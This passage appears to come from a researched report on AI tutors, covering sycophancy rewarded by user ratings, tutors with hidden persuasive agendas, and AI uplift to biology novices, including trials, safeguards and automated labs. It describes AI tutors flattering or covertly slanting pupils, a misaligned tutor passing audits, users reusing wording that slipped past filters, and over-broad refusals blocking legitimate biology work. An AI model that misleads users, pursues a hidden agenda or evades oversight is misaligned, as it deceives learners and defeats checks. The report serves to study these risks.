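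Among users who pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the risky conversations got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have taken actions that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. But people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Since people can't object to errors they haven't noticed, a company that trains its tutor on such ratings may reward it for misleading them. Training can also reduce sycophancy, which Anthropic reports has declined in newer models.

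### How much damage to expect

Several things limit the harm a bad tutor can do. The effects of persuasion fade, most pupils also have teachers, books and friends, and exams expose many errors. The misconceptions in EduFrameTrap are of well-known kinds, so a pupil whose tutor has endorsed one may well lose marks for it and find out that it is wrong. But the manager will not take an exam, and a school exam will not reveal that an economics tutor always presents one side of a debate more persuasively.

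Sycophancy and a hidden agenda also affect pupils' beliefs differently. A sycophantic tutor confirms each pupil's own mistake, so two colleagues who learned from it will often disagree and may discover that one of them is wrong. A tutor with an agenda pushes everyone the same way, so its pupils will tend to agree with each other and are less likely to notice a problem. Velez and colleagues recommend audits in which an outsider looks for this pattern by asking the tutor the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

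These risks could be greater for children. The experiments on erring and persuasive chatbots all tested adults, so we can't tell from them how a ten-year-old would respond. Children generally know less about a subject than adults, and in Li and colleagues' study the people who knew least lost the most. Children may also use the same tutor for years, while the longest of these experiments exposed people to a slanted chatbot for eight weeks.

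Even a tiny effect on each pupil can matter when a tutor has many pupils. A human tutor who slants lessons might reach a few dozen pupils a year. If one AI tutor taught 5 million future voters and persuaded 1% of them to change sides, that would be 50,000 people. Velez and colleagues did not show that covert persuasion has even that much effect, but they acknowledge that a small effect could decide a close election.

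The greatest danger of a slanted lesson is probably that nobody would notice it for a long time. Railway learned of the PocketOS deletion within ten minutes because a business had stopped working. A slanted lesson interrupts nothing, and the pupil may give it a good rating. In the earlier count, errors halve every three and a half months after someone finds the fault, so the later errors add up to about five months' worth at the full rate. If the fault goes unnoticed for two years, over four-fifths of the damage comes before anyone finds it. Finding faults sooner would therefore prevent more harm than helping people forget the faulty lessons faster.

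*Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) advises schools to check, before using a tutor, that it can stay supportive without dropping a correction. A school could repeat the check each time the supplier updates the model. Since a misaligned tutor might still pass, the school should also test its pupils without the tutor, using questions from someone who has not relied on the same AI.

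## Teaching dangerous skills to novices in biology

Even when a tutor is accurate and unbiased, its lessons can help a pupil who wants to hurt people do more harm. This is misuse, one of the four ways to fail. People worry about it most in biology, where someone with the right laboratory skills might be able to start an epidemic.

### Refusing a request and recalling a skill

Someone who relies on an AI to do a harmful task for them has to go back to it every time. Each request gives the developer a chance to refuse it, record it or close the account. Anthropic's 2026 risk report lists such measures, including filters that run during a conversation, monitoring afterwards and controls on who gets access.

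A developer can refuse to give a lesson, but it cannot take back a skill someone has already learned. Suppose a harmful task takes 20 requests and the developer catches one request in ten. The chance that it misses all 20 is about 12%. Someone who has the AI do the task three times makes 60 requests, and the chance of missing them all falls to about 0.2%. Someone who learned the task in 20 lessons can repeat it without making any more requests, so the chance stays at 12%. AI that does the work has less of a safety advantage if people can reuse wording that once escaped detection.

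These controls stop some people. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes cases among the company's own users. But filters work only when they are switched on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Developers also can't refuse requests, log use or cut off access once people have downloaded a model to their own computers, so a downloaded model that does the work is as hard to take back as knowledge someone has been taught.

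Refusals also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate users. The model still refused riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Lessons are particularly hard to filter because a beginner who means harm starts with the same basic techniques as one who wants a job in a hospital laboratory.

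### Eight weeks in a laboratory

How much this matters depends on whether AI can make novices capable of laboratory work. By early 2025 a leading model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that this result did not show whether novices could use the model to do laboratory work they could not do before.

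*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which the research group Active Site tested this. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, with no instruction except safety training. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

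The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, and with forecasts by biology experts and people with a good record of predicting events.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Core tasks: planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
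| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. That is too few to estimate the size of any effect on this measure with much precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

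The other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and on the cell-growing task they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed statistical significance, even by a lenient test that looked only for a benefit. The difference was clearer among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. People with AI also got further through the other tasks, even when they did not finish them.

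After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Participants who had AI kept it through the final measurements, so the trial does not show how much they could do without it. The participants who succeeded had done the lab work themselves and probably kept some of the skill. The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

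### Why good answers did not become good work

A model can do well on written questions and still be little help in the lab. Experts write most biology tests for AI in precise technical language, with the relevant details included. A novice may leave those details out, not know what to ask, or fail to recognise a wrong answer. In one study, participants who used AI lost confidence in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

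Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Real experiments sometimes fail for unclear reasons. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built from the charts and images in published papers may leave out such failures, since researchers choose clean examples for publication.

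Many people took the trial as proof that the need for *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down, protects the world from novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, weakens that conclusion. It looks at one core task that began with planning at a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed an early planning step, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made handwork look like the main obstacle.

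According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. But the AI often gave wrong advice, and more people would probably have succeeded with better advice.

The AI's errors may have kept novices from acquiring a dangerous skill, whereas in every other case in this report, errors make using AI more dangerous. That protection is disappearing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

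*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes hands-on techniques, which people can often learn in weeks, from expert judgement about unfamiliar failures, which can take years. It argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because hands-on skills are so common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) also argues that relying on tacit knowledge gives a false sense of security. Both papers offer arguments rather than trial results, and in the Active Site trial very few novices finished the core tasks within eight weeks. But eight weeks is not long for someone determined to learn, so the trial does not refute the papers.

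### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices did not have to do lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants either could use several AI models or had only the internet. The ten without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions, while the 47 with technical training each worked in only one.

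Novices got about 5% of the answers right without AI and just over 17% with it, after adjusting for differences between people and problems. The share of correct answers was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%.

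AI helped novices on every test except a long virology exercise, where those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given the novices the published paper that the exercise was based on, so part of the AI's value on other problems may come from finding the right source.

Much of this improvement probably came from the AI doing the work for the novices rather than teaching them. Many answers appeared to contain text written by the models, and people who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices using AI. The study shows that AI can give novices expert answers, but not that they become experts, because nobody tested what they could do afterwards without it.

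Almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign that safeguards were hard to get past. This is worrying for anyone who relies on refusals, though some questions came from general science tests that a filter would have little reason to block. The models were also from 2025, and developers have changed their safeguards since.

### What newer models can do

The newest models contain far more knowledge than those in either study. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61% on the same test of practical virology problems, while experts scored 21.6%. That score is for a version with the biology filters off and excludes questions the model refused, so ordinary users would get less help. The model did better than its predecessor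 in some areas and worse in others, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability.

SecureBio also found that an early version of the model refused only about 2% of a set of hazardous requests when its separate filters were turned off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

Companies have begun to say openly that their models could help someone cause harm. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

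Anthropic reached the same conclusion about experts for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after teams of specialists used the model to plan research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that graders estimated the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not said what score would have changed it.

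None of these assessments shows whether a novice could now do the bench work. No one appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial, at the same scale, with 2026 models. The result would matter to forecasters, who said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a fivefold effect in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

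### Defenders, harmless skills and automated laboratories

The same lessons can train people who prevent epidemics. A hospital in a poor country might use an AI tutor to give laboratory staff training it could not otherwise afford. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an essay by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes how AI is changing public health work and the systems that monitor for outbreaks. But defenders and attackers do not gain equally. Most defenders already have colleagues and teachers, whereas a lone attacker may have no other source of help. One successful attacker could also create work for thousands of defenders.

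Developers can try to favour defenders by checking who their users are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory could then use Mythos to train its staff in work that Fable's safeguards block.

Another reply is that very few people who learn biology want to hurt anyone. Suppose an AI tutor taught basic laboratory work to 100,000 people, and one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm. There would be about a 10% chance that the group included such a person, and most such people would still lack the judgement, equipment or materials to succeed. Denying the other pupils an education to stop that person would make little sense. The argument is weaker for rare skills with few peaceful uses,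 because the people who seek them out are not a random sample of the public, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

Some protections still work after a person has learned the skill. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Controls on materials might stop a lone attacker who already knows what to do. They would do much less against a government's weapons programme, which, according to the analysis, other countries mostly have to deter.

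The strongest reply to the case against AI tutors is that an AI that could do the work itself would lower the barrier further, because its user would not have to learn anything. In the computer-based study, beginners would often have done better by accepting the best model's answers than by trying to work with it. AI may also become able to do the lab work for them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment.

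AutoDNA still needs skilled people. In the demonstrations, they built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, interpreted some results and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner stresses that these demonstrations were limited and do not show that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work. But a laboratory like this could eventually give an unskilled person abilities that the Active Site participants did not gain in eight weeks.

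An automated laboratory would also have an operator, who could check each request, keep a record and refuse customers. AI that does the work could therefore be safer than AI that teaches, provided a careful operator controls it. It could be more dangerous if nobody controls it, for example if people could buy the equipment and run it with a downloaded model, because they would need neither the skill nor anyone's permission.
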